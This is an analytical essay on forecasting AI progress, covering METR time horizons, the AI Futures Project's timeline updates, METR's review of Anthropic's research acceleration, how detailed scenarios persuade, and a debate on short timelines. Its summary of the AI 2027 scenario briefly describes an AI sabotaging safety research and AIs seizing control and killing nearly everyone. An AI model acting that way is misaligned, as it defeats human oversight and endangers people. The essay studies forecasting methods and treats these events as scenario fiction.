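AI companies know how well their models perform on the tasks staff give them, and OpenAI published some of this data on 18 November 2026. It reported that its models do worse on the tasks its employees assign than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original suite. According to Newsroom America, people disagree about how to interpret the difference.

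Three days later, the author and investor Ramez Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that such data contradict forecasts based on METR's chart. He compares two horizons, both at 80% success. He projects the first, a model's horizon on METR's tasks, from its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single number. The second comes from the company's internal data. For matching models, the projected horizon is 33 times the internal one for OpenAI and 41 times for Google. He also projects a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models of 1 September, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, implying internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. (Faisal gives an adjusted figure of 16 minutes for OpenAI.) Naam also finds that the gap has been growing.

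Critics replied that the ECI might not be the right measure, and that Anthropic, whose data Naam mostly lacked, might be far ahead of the other two companies. They also pointed out that staff may sometimes give an agent a job that nobody could complete as described, whereas most of the tasks in METR's suite have been completed by at least one person.

Even a modest share of impossible tasks can greatly shorten an agent's 80% horizon without any change in its ability. Suppose an agent would succeed at 80% of one-hour tasks if all of them were possible, and that its success follows the curve above with *b* equal to 1. If 15% of tasks are impossible, the agent needs to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, which it can do only on tasks of 15 minutes or less. If 18% are impossible, the limit falls to six minutes. If 20% are impossible, no task is short enough.

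An unusually large gap between the 50% and 80% horizons could be a sign of impossible tasks, but it could also mean that the agents are bad at some kind of work. Suppose OpenAI's agents had a 50% horizon of two hours on the company's own tasks, ten times their 80% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet on METR's tasks, the 50% horizon was only four times the 80% horizon. The larger gap would appear if agents failed a group of tasks however short the tasks were, whether because those tasks were impossible or because the agents lacked the skill. Someone could find out which by giving the failed tasks to people.

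Part of the gap probably comes from how people measure task length. An employee who knows the project may finish in 20 minutes what would take METR's newcomer an hour or more, so the same task can look shorter in a company's data. METR also never claimed that its horizons carry over to other work, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Naam's ratios are therefore good evidence against the bridging premise that horizons carry over, which many readers of the chart had supplied, but not against METR's measurements.

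A constant gap would also put ability at real work only about a year and a half behind the scores, since a factor of 33 is about five doublings at the current rate. A growing gap would matter more, because it would mean that ability at real work is improving more slowly than the scores. Naam's evidence that the gap is growing covers only a few months in 2026.

### Benchmarks and gaps

In early 2025 Eli Lifland, a forecaster who later worked on the AI Futures Project's model, gave an argument that states its bridging premise in pieces. His endpoint was AI that makes the algorithms behind AI improve about five times as fast as they would have without it. His argument goes like this:

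1. AI could reach that endpoint by almost fully automating research engineering, the work of running experiments, if it also chose experiments as well as the median researcher at a leading company.
2. The most relevant benchmark is RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks. On past trends, there was roughly an even chance that AI would saturate it by the end of 2025.
3. Several gaps separate saturating RE-Bench from automating the job. Real projects take longer, give worse feedback and involve much more code, and the AI has to be cheaper or faster than people. There may also be gaps that nobody has noticed.
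4. AI could plausibly cross these gaps within a few years, so the endpoint could plausibly arrive by the end of 2028.
5. With research moving that fast, AGI might follow within about a year, if the AI at the endpoint didn't already count as AGI.

Lifland called the fourth step the most important and said he was very uncertain about it. The list is still useful because a critic can say which gap will take longest to close, and researchers can try to measure that gap.

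One critic objected that the list has a built-in bias. Anything people can measure well becomes a benchmark, and developers then train their models to improve on it. The gaps are whatever is left over, so progress on them should be slower than on benchmarks, and nobody can tell how much slower. The critic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would beat him in a programming contest but couldn't do his job for a day, or probably even for an hour, and he couldn't say exactly what was missing.

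Another reader thought the argument assumed that AGI needs no fundamentally new ideas. RE-Bench consists of fairly straightforward engineering, so if AGI depends on new concepts, as Deutsch believes, AI could automate the engineering without making progress on the harder part. Lifland replied that he was forecasting the overall speed of research and took no position on new concepts, but he agreed that the method becomes weaker if nearly all the important progress comes from them.

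METR tries to turn one of these gaps into a benchmark with its task of designing tests of AI. AI systems went from clearly below the bar to borderline on this task in a year, which is faster than someone who expected no progress on judgement would have predicted. But this is only one kind of task, and once companies can measure performance on it, they can also train for it.

### The AI Futures Project in April and August

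The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, publishes a model that uses measurements like these to forecast when AI will reach certain milestones. The first is the Automated Coder, an AI so good at coding that a leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. This is much narrower than advanced AI. The original model used METR's horizons to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need.

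In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). METR had revised its suite and tested new models, and both now thought that horizons were doubling every 4 or 4.5 months instead of every 5.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

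A simplified calculation shows how much each change matters. Suppose an AI's 80% horizon is one hour, and count a year of work as 2,000 hours. Reaching three years takes 12.6 doublings, which would take 69 months at the old rate and 50 months if each doubling took four months. Lowering the requirement to one year cuts the 50 months to 44. The faster doubling time, which came mostly from data, therefore saves about three times as many months as the lower requirement, which came from an impression of one model.

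By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) were openly unhappy with the time-horizon method. They wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. People also disagreed about whether horizons would grow faster than exponentially, which could change the forecast date enormously. The forecasters therefore added two methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one, their favourite, based on how much AI speeds up programmers.

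The speed-up method is easier to interpret, because a speed-up of 1 means that AI makes no difference. The simple version assumes that the speed-up minus 1 grows exponentially:

months to wait = doubling time × log₂((required speed-up − 1) / (current speed-up − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current speed-up of 2, a required speed-up of 20 and a doubling time of five months. Subtracting 1 from each speed-up gives a ratio of 19, or about 4.2 doublings. These would take 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

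The estimate's weak point is its figure for the current speed-up. A METR study found a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4 in April, which is probably too high. With the other inputs unchanged, the estimated date is May 2029 for a speed-up of 1.2 and September 2027 for a speed-up of 4.

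All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. The agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had chosen the inputs for each method. After weighing everything, Kokotajlo settled on a median of November 2027, Brendan Halstead on January 2029 and Lifland on January 2030. Lifland also gave a one-in-ten chance to a date after 2070.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

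Much better evidence about speed-up exists inside the companies, and in 2026 Anthropic let METR look at some of it. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, held about fifteen interviews, studied internal data and took no payment. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

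The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Its scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave only 1.4, perhaps because the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump followed by a return to the old rate of progress, but that unreleased models make this hard to believe.

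METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, and that they found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

Most of the reasons for these conclusions are missing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had removed material and whether its findings depended on it. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who didn't work on the assessment or see the full version, adds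 that the missing parts include the reasons for attributing most of the current speed-up to AI.

A reader can therefore check the arithmetic behind 1.9 but has to take the 80% on trust. METR deserves some trust, because it has a good reputation and no obvious motive to exaggerate. But it says that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders can't tell whether they would have interpreted it the same way.

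One example shows how much a summary can leave out. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered it plausible that it had passed 2 overall. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

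Cotra argues that doubling overall progress requires a far larger increase in what researchers get done. Suppose better software normally supplies 60% of progress and larger training runs supply the rest. If training runs grow at their old pace, software has to improve about 2.7 times as fast for the total to double (0.6 × 2.7 + 0.4 is about 2). She then assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally to software research, so that

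research output = √(labour × computing power)

If computing power is fixed, producing 2.7 times the output takes about seven times the labour. Since ideas also get harder to find as research speeds up, she guesses that the true figure is about ten times. Anthropic's staff report a speed-up of about twelvefold. *My picture of the present in AI* does the same kind of calculation in reverse, and estimates that a 1.6-fold speed-up in engineering makes AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast.

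Cotra takes the tenfold figure as a sign of how dramatic the change is. It could equally be a reason to doubt the doubling. If Naam's figures are right, OpenAI's agents reach 80% success only on internal tasks of about 12 minutes or less, and it isn't obvious how such agents could make researchers ten times as productive. Anthropic's unreleased models may be much better, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that would show it.

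### The November revision

METR's assessment changed the AI Futures Project's forecasts more than any other evidence. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it used to. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three.

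The group now focused on a later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher. A company reaches it when it would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. Kokotajlo had given this a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Now all the forecasters thought it would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which is a stricter standard than advanced AI.

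They estimated the date in several ways. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gave the second half of 2027, and extending the speed-ups that employees report gave mid-2028. They then ran their full model and kept only the simulated histories in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November 2026, which gave a median of February 2027. When they also required the speed-up to have been only 1.2 in May, the date moved later, because growth in the remaining histories was slower than usual.

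Keeping only those histories treats the 1.7 speed-up as known, but it is an estimate based partly on METR's guess of 80%. Someone who trusted the August model should have kept some doubt that the speed-up was that large. If, for illustration, METR were five times as likely to reach such an estimate when the speed-up really was that large as when it wasn't, the model's 4% would rise to only about 17%. The forecasters could fairly answer that a model is probably wrong when new evidence is so far from what it predicted. They did look for mistakes in the model, but reached no firm conclusions.

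The forecast still needs a premise linking benchmark performance to research ability. The index behind METR's estimate consists mostly of tasks with clear answers, but a Superhuman AI Researcher would also have to decide which questions are worth asking. METR's judgement tasks, published ten days after the revision, come closer to that kind of work, and the models were still weak at them.

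## Detailed scenarios of the future as evidence

The AI Futures Project is better known for AI 2027, a scenario it published in April 2025, than for its forecasting model. A scenario is a detailed account of how the future might go, and in this one AI overtakes people at every mental task by the end of 2027. Almost a million people visited the website within weeks. Much of the scenario describes events that no trend line covers, such as a vote on whether to slow down, so it isn't obvious that reading it should change anyone's estimate of when advanced AI will arrive.

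### What a story can contribute

A scenario can show that a set of claims is consistent. In his scenario *What 2026 looks like* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo quotes the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who wanted someone to write down world GDP for every year up to an intelligence explosion. Shlegeris couldn't write even one consistent version unless the explosion was ridiculously fast. A finished scenario addresses that complaint, but it proves only that its author found no contradiction. Tsiolkovsky's rocket equation was much better evidence that spaceflight was possible, because anyone could check the numbers.

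Writing a story can also reveal assumptions its author hadn't noticed. AI 2027 has two endings, one in which the leading company races on and disaster follows, and one in which it slows down and things go well. In Filan's interview *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that the team tried for a while to write a good ending that would still work if a pause of two or three months weren't enough to make AI safe, but nothing they wrote seemed realistic. So the hopeful ending depends on researchers solving the safety problem within months, and people who expect a similar outcome may be assuming this too.

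Scenarios with dates and numbers also contain predictions that people can check, such as that OpenAI's annualised revenue will reach $18 billion by the end of 2025. A claim like "AI will soon be a huge business" is too vague to mark right or wrong.

Whether a story should raise or lower a probability is a harder question. Kokotajlo thinks it can do either. In Collier's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026), he says that people sometimes dismiss a possibility as crazy, then work through it and find that each step makes sense, while at other times they find plot holes they can't fix. Either reaction can be reasonable without new observations, just as a chess player learns about a position by thinking several moves ahead. But a story can also make its ending feel more likely for bad reasons.

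### Why detail persuades

According to the conjunction rule, two things can't be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A)

Adding a detail to a story can't raise the story's probability, because the probability of the detail given the rest of the story is at most 1. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1983 that people regularly break this rule. They described a woman called Linda as outspoken, bright and deeply concerned about discrimination, and asked students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second. Critics have suggested that some students took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who wasn't a feminist.

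That excuse doesn't apply to another of their experiments, in which separate groups of professional forecasters each saw only one version of a question. In 1982, one group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The average estimates were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the suspension with an invasion.

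The two averages can't both be right, but the experiment doesn't show which is wrong. Reading about the invasion may have made the second group too confident, or the first group's estimate may have been too low because they hadn't thought of Poland. In the second case, the longer story would have helped them by reminding them of a way relations could break down.

Imagining an event can make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. People who had imagined a candidate winning then thought he was more likely to win than people who had imagined his opponent winning did. In 1985, Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and colleagues told students about an invented disease that was supposedly spreading on campus. Imagining catching the disease made students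 think they were more likely to get it if the symptoms were easy to picture, such as headaches, but less likely if the symptoms were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver.

Well-written scenarios call for caution because being easy to picture doesn't make an event more likely. Scott Alexander rewrote AI 2027 to make it engaging, and Lifland thinks this contributed a lot to its success. A leaked memo and a stolen AI model are easy to picture. A story in which engineers spend fifteen years slowly fixing one weakness after another would be dull, but that doesn't affect how likely it is. Readers who find AI 2027 convincing could try writing an equally detailed story in which advanced AI arrives in 2045. The project encouraged something similar by offering prizes for the best alternative scenarios.

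### Multiplying the steps

Suppose a story has ten steps, each with a 90% chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. The chance that the whole story comes true is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Someone could find every step very plausible and still have good reason to bet against the story.

But 35% is the chance that the whole story comes true. The ending must be at least as likely, since different paths can lead to it, as in the earlier example of the commuter. If three other stories, each with a 10% chance, have the same ending, and at most one of the four can come true, the ending has a 65% chance. Some steps may also be unnecessary for the ending. In AI 2027, China steals a leading AI model, which intensifies the race, but the AI could have kept improving without the theft. If four of the ten steps are unnecessary in this way, the other six give the ending a 53% chance.

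Dividing a claim into stages can also make its estimated probability too low. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. A 50% chance at each gives about 2% overall. Trump won, which a 2% estimate doesn't rule out, but Yudkowsky blames the method and calls the mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. A candidate who has survived four stages is evidently stronger than he first looked, so his chance at the fifth should be raised, and people tend not to raise it enough. They are also reluctant to give any stage a probability close to 100%. If the right figure for each of ten stages is 98%, the chance of passing all ten is 82%, but someone who cautiously puts each at 90% will get 35%.

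A forecaster can also estimate the probability of the ending directly, as a safeguard. If her immediate answer is 70% but multiplying the probabilities of her ten steps gives 35%, she should check for step probabilities that are too low and for paths she has left out before accepting either number.

A story made entirely of likely events can be misleading in another way. Lifland gives the example of a 3% chance each month that something extremely strange happens. In any single month, most likely nothing strange will happen, so an author who always picks the most likely outcome will never include a strange event. But over the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027, the chance of at least one is 63%. Lifland suspects that AI 2027 was too normal, although including more strange events would have given critics more to object to.

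### Steinhardt's third anchor

Thought experiments are scenarios with nearly all the detail removed. Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted AI researchers to take them more seriously. In *Thought experiments provide a third anchor* (2022), he calls any class of things that might resemble future AI an "anchor" and recommends using several.

Current AI systems are the obvious anchor for predicting future ones, but larger systems have repeatedly gained abilities that nobody designed and that earlier trends didn't predict. Human beings are another anchor, and they suggest that AI will eventually do whatever people now do better than machines, though not how soon. Comparisons with people are also persuasive even when they are wrong. One reader thought this worry was misplaced, since people are almost the only known example of a thing that thinks.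 Steinhardt replied that he was reluctant to rely on a class with one member.

His third anchor is an ideal optimiser, a machine that pursues its goal perfectly. The best-known example is Nick Bostrom's AI that is told to make paperclips and turns the whole planet into paperclip factories. Steinhardt values this anchor because its predictions differ so much from those of the other two. But it leaves out nearly everything researchers know about neural networks, including that they often generalise in natural ways and change smoothly during training. He thinks people who rely on it are too pessimistic as a result. He also thinks that thought experiments in general can point to a problem but are poor at getting the details right.

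Steinhardt also describes a thought experiment of his own that doesn't involve a perfect optimiser. Suppose an AI did most of its learning while people were using it instead of during training. Its developers' training might then have less influence on its behaviour, and the change could be sudden because learning during use is much faster. A reader can find this possibility worth investigating without believing a long scenario about the future.

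*Anchor weights for ML* gives current systems a weight of 4 as a guide to future AI, complex systems such as economies and ecosystems 3, thought experiments 2, and humans only 0.3. It allows for reversing the weights of current systems and thought experiments, but rejects a ratio of five to one in either direction as indefensible. A reader objected that such weights mean little until someone asks a specific question. The objection seems right for dates, because imagining an ideal optimiser may suggest how an advanced AI would behave, but not how many years researchers will need to build one. The series' introduction, *More Is Different for AI*, adds that well-chosen experiments on current systems can reveal a lot about future ones.

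### AI 2027

Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, combine trends with invention. They wrote the scenario one period at a time, continuing each from the last. When they reached an ending, they threw the draft away and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out a situation, and got comments from more than a hundred people.

The story follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. In 2025, AI agents are impressive but unreliable. By early 2026, AI is helping OpenBrain improve its algorithms 50% faster than it would without it, and late that year AI begins to take some jobs. In early 2027, AI comes close to fully automating coding, and China steals OpenBrain's best model. By the end of the year, AI has improved itself until it is better than people at everything. Staff find signs that it is sabotaging safety research, and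 a committee votes on whether to slow down. If the company races on, AIs are effectively running the world by 2030 and kill nearly everyone with a biological weapon. If it slows down, its researchers have just enough time to make the AI safe.

Up to the end of 2026, the story mostly extends existing trends. After that, it depends on how much AI speeds up its own development, and the authors thought this part could plausibly happen up to five times slower or faster. They also knew that many of the details were unlikely. The team had to choose some goals for the AI, for example, and Lifland recalls giving the ones they chose perhaps a 10% or 20% chance.

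Many people took the title as a prediction. In November 2025, the team added a note explaining that 2027 had been their modal year, the year they thought most likely, and that their medians were somewhat later. If a forecaster gives 2027 a 15% chance and every other year less, 2027 is her modal year, but she still thinks there is an 85% chance that AGI won't arrive that year. According to Lifland, Kokotajlo's median was close to 2027 when the team started writing and had moved later by the time they published. Moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work, so they kept the date.

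### The disputed growth curve

The scenario came with a mathematical forecast of when AI would become a superhuman coder, able to do a programmer's job far faster and more cheaply. The blogger and computational physicist titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, attacked this forecast, and especially its growth curve for METR's time horizons. The forecasters had given about 40% of the probability to a curve on which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *T* months, then

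time for *n* doublings = *T* × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

They set *T* at 4.5 months. The total then never exceeds 45 months, however large *n* becomes, so the horizon becomes infinite in less than four years.

This makes the other inputs nearly irrelevant. The forecasters started from a horizon of 15 minutes. One of them thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of six weeks, about ten doublings away, which the curve reaches in 29 months. Lifland set the requirement at ten years, a horizon 80 times as long, but the curve gets there less than eight months later. If AI had instead started with a horizon of one nanosecond, nearly a trillion times shorter, it would still reach six weeks within 45 months. (These figures leave out the further speed-up from AI helping with research, which the full model included.)

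A curve like this can still be a fair approximation over a short period. One argument for it was that someone who can do a week's work may need few extra skills to do a year's. But titotal doubted this, since AI learns from examples and there are far more tutorials for short jobs than for long ones. Another argument was that growth had sped up in 2024, but many other curves also bend upwards. titotal fitted two curves to METR's data that matched it about equally well, and one predicted an infinite horizon by 2030 while the other predicted a horizon of a few months. Six curves, each with some argument behind it, gave dates for the superhuman coder ranging from 2026 to never.

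Lifland accepted some of the criticisms, removed one of the arguments for the curve, and published a new version with later dates. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomes the critique's substance but objects that titotal sometimes demands too close a match with past data.

Growth has sped up since then, with METR's estimate of the doubling time falling from seven months to less than four. This supports accelerating growth in general but not the particular curve. Using one forecaster's central inputs and including the research speed-up, titotal calculated that the curve would reach a six-week horizon by mid-2026. In November 2026, the best models METR had tested had a horizon of about one working week.

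### Grading the scenario

Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the AI 2027 scenario with what had happened in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026). They concluded that its quantitative measures were advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace and that most of its qualitative predictions were on schedule. In July, they revised the figure to about 75%, based on a preliminary look at newer data.

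The average covers very different results. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, a checked selection of SWE-bench's software problems, the scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%, so the gain was less than a fifth of what was predicted. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion a few months later than predicted. The speed-up of AI research was also behind the forecast, mainly because the team had overestimated the initial speed-up.

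The grade for time horizons depends on which prediction is used for comparison. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the April 2025 model that matched the story's dates, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the curve on the scenario's website. The website's curve contained an error. Months before the grading, titotal had pointed out that the model hadn't produced this curve and that people were nonetheless treating new results close to it as support for the forecast.

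The overall figure also depends on the method used to calculate it. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions gives 75%, and the median prediction was at 84%. To their credit, they prefer the category average, which is lower, but they graded their own predictions.

In the scenario, AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the predicted pace, that would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 75%, it would happen between roughly August 2027 and the end of 2028. But nobody can learn how fast AI will improve itself from a pace measured in 2025, before the scenario's rapid self-improvement begins. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which moved their estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The project has since revised its forecasts to earlier dates.

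The real speed-up in AI research may have caught up with the one in the story. In the story, AI makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast in early 2026 and three times as fast by January 2027. Anthropic's private estimate of its own speed-up in 2026, just below two times, is between those figures, though it may not measure quite the same thing.

### The scenario of 2021

Kokotajlo had tried the method before. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release, he wrote *What 2026 looks like*, starting with 2022 and writing each later year as though the earlier ones had come true. He also posted it with "(Daniel's median future)" added to the title, so it was closer to a central guess than AI 2027 was. He fully expected reality to diverge from the story quickly, and he challenged anyone who held this against him to produce an equally detailed and more accurate story that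 they had written in 2021.

*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) grades 35 predictions for the first three years:

| Year | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

The grader spent about an hour on the grading and relied mostly on intuition, so the totals are rough. Some of the predictions were easy, such as that hype would be building in 2022, but others were impressive. Kokotajlo predicted that the largest training run by 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which was close. He also predicted that by 2025 developers would care less about making models bigger than about making them run longer before answering.

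He was much less accurate about society. He expected AI propaganda to divide the internet into separate territories for the Western left, the Western right, China and Russia. He told Collier that he had basically been wrong about this, though he isn't sure how much hidden propaganda there is. He also thought the chip shortage would ease in 2024, and that AI would learn to act as an assistant by playing games such as Diplomacy. Developers trained it on mathematics, coding and web research instead. He got the outcome and its approximate timing right but the path wrong, as the conjunction rule would lead one to expect.

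The grader found that the 2021 story underestimated AI's capabilities, whereas AI 2027 overestimated the pace of progress in 2025, so the method doesn't seem to err consistently in one direction. The 2021 story's success is a good reason to take Kokotajlo's later forecasts seriously. It would be a stronger reason if people had also graded the scenarios that other forecasters wrote in 2021, since his is famous partly because it turned out well.

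## Weighing an argument against measured progress

Someone who has reached a probability by argument will eventually see a new benchmark result and have to decide how much to revise it. Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic, but it is harder to judge how likely the result would have been if the argument were wrong.

### One benchmark, then ten

Suppose a woman gives a 20% chance to the claim that current methods will reach advanced AI within five years. She thinks developers will solve a certain difficult benchmark this year with probability 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.6 if it is false, since companies train hard for benchmarks either way. If they solve it, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, so her odds go from 1:4 to 1.5:4 and her probability rises to 27%. If they fail, the ratio is 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25, so her odds fall to 1:16 and her probability drops to 6%.

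She thought success 66% likely overall (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6), so a success changes her view only a little, and a failure changes it more.

Suppose developers solve ten benchmarks, and she multiplies her odds by 1.5 for each. Her odds grow by a factor of about 58, and her probability rises to 94%. This is a mistake, for the same reason that a second dark night at the neighbours' house is weaker evidence than the first. Treating the ten results as independent implies that if the claim is false, the chance of developers solving all ten is only 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%. But she chose 0.6 because companies train for benchmarks, and that affects all ten. If the benchmarks overlap so much that a model which solves one will solve the rest, the other nine add no evidence and her probability should stay at 27%. If each later success has a probability of 0.99 when the claim is true and 0.97 when it is false,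 the nine together raise her probability only to 31%.

She would learn more from a single test on which the two possibilities clearly differ. If success has a probability of 0.5 when the claim is true and 0.05 when it is false, seeing a success raises her confidence in the claim from 20% to 71%. Finding such a test requires an argument about what current methods would be unable to do if they were going to fall short. Arguments can also weaken evidence. If a friend persuades her that developers would have solved the first benchmark 85% of the time even if the claim were false, their success on it raises her confidence only to 21%.

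People sometimes update fairly modestly on measured progress. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raises its author's probability that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%, which implies a combined likelihood ratio of about 2.4. Much of the new evidence is about software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. People disagree about how well success at such tasks predicts success at work that needs new ideas.

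### A demand to justify the induction

In *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen pressed Abram Demski on this point. Both had worked at MIRI, and both wanted AGI research to stop because they thought it could kill everyone. But Demski gave about a 50% chance that an AI would be rapidly improving itself without limit by 2029, and at one point 60% by 2030. Benson-Tilsen put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 1% or less.

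In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Benson-Tilsen defines AGI as something that affects the world enormously in the way humanity does, by figuring out how to figure things out. An AI that did most office work but never had an important new idea wouldn't qualify.

He thought people with short timelines were relying on an argument they rarely spelled out:

1. AI systems keep succeeding at new tasks.
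2. They may still do much worse at truly novel or creative tasks.
3. By induction from the first point, current research will soon produce systems that succeed at those too.

He wanted to know what justifies the induction. One answer is that AI has been handling steadily more novel tasks and will continue to. Another is that AI needn't be creative itself, because it can help human researchers develop creative AI. A third is that current systems are already creative. Each answer needs different evidence, and he complained that people switched between them.

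His own argument starts from the prior that general intelligence probably requires several ideas about algorithms. A computer doesn't contain those ideas by accident, just as a pile of steel doesn't happen to be a bridge. Evolution found them through an enormous search. Since there is no strong evidence that people have found most of them, he thinks a forecaster should spread the probability of advanced AI arriving over many decades.

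He also thought people had drawn only one of two lessons from language models. They had correctly concluded that the models were surprisingly general, but they should also have concluded that holding a conversation takes less general intelligence than everyone had supposed. Many people drew a similar lesson about chess from Deep Blue.

Demski first replied that language models had advanced from the level of a schoolchild to that of a graduate student in about six years, and that it would be an odd coincidence if they stopped near the human level. Benson-Tilsen pointed out that the models learn from human writing, so stopping there would not be a coincidence. Demski agreed that this defeated the argument as he had stated it.

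Demski next made a better argument, based on how training methods had changed. A model that only imitates text can at best do what people can write. In 2022, developers began training models on people's ratings of their answers, which raised the limit to what people can recognise as good. In 2024, they began rewarding models for answers that a program could check, which raised the limit to whatever anyone can test. A company that had changed its methods twice in four years could presumably do so again. Demski also doubted that the models' need for huge amounts of data was a basic limitation, because models in the BabyLM Challenge had reached the level of GPT-2 after training on about as much language as a person encounters. This did not persuade Benson-Tilsen, because GPT-2 was far worse than the models they were discussing.

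Demski compared AI progress to water rising behind a dam. The water had been less than an inch deep for a long time and was now several feet deep, so he thought it was reasonable to worry about a flood even without knowing the dam's exact height. Benson-Tilsen answered that the water had risen because someone had opened another dam upstream, the stock of human writing, and that the upstream dam was now fully open. Demski thought the first flood would burst a second dam, because even an AI with no originality could combine and test the ideas people already have. In his field, a professor's idea might take graduate students thirty years to implement, and such an AI could cut that to weeks.

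This last reply seems to me the strongest part of Demski's case, because it doesn't depend on the disputed induction.

Benson-Tilsen accepted that AI could speed up research, but thought it probably wouldn't more than double the pace of the research that matters, because that research needs ideas so big that most people never have one and a genius has only a few in a lifetime.

### Whack-a-mole

Mateusz, who attended a live session of the debate, thought it had turned into a game of whack-a-mole, in which Benson-Tilsen would name a shortcoming of language models, Demski would suggest a fix, and another shortcoming would come up. People who worry about AI safety often tell optimists to expect unforeseen problems, however many known ones they can fix. Mateusz thought Demski should likewise expect unforeseen obstacles to superintelligence.

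Demski argued that safety work differs from capabilities work because the first safety problem that people miss may kill them, while a company that fails to make its AI more capable can try again. He added that developers don't have to fix every weakness in AI themselves. If they fix the ones that stop AI from doing AI research, AI can help with the rest.

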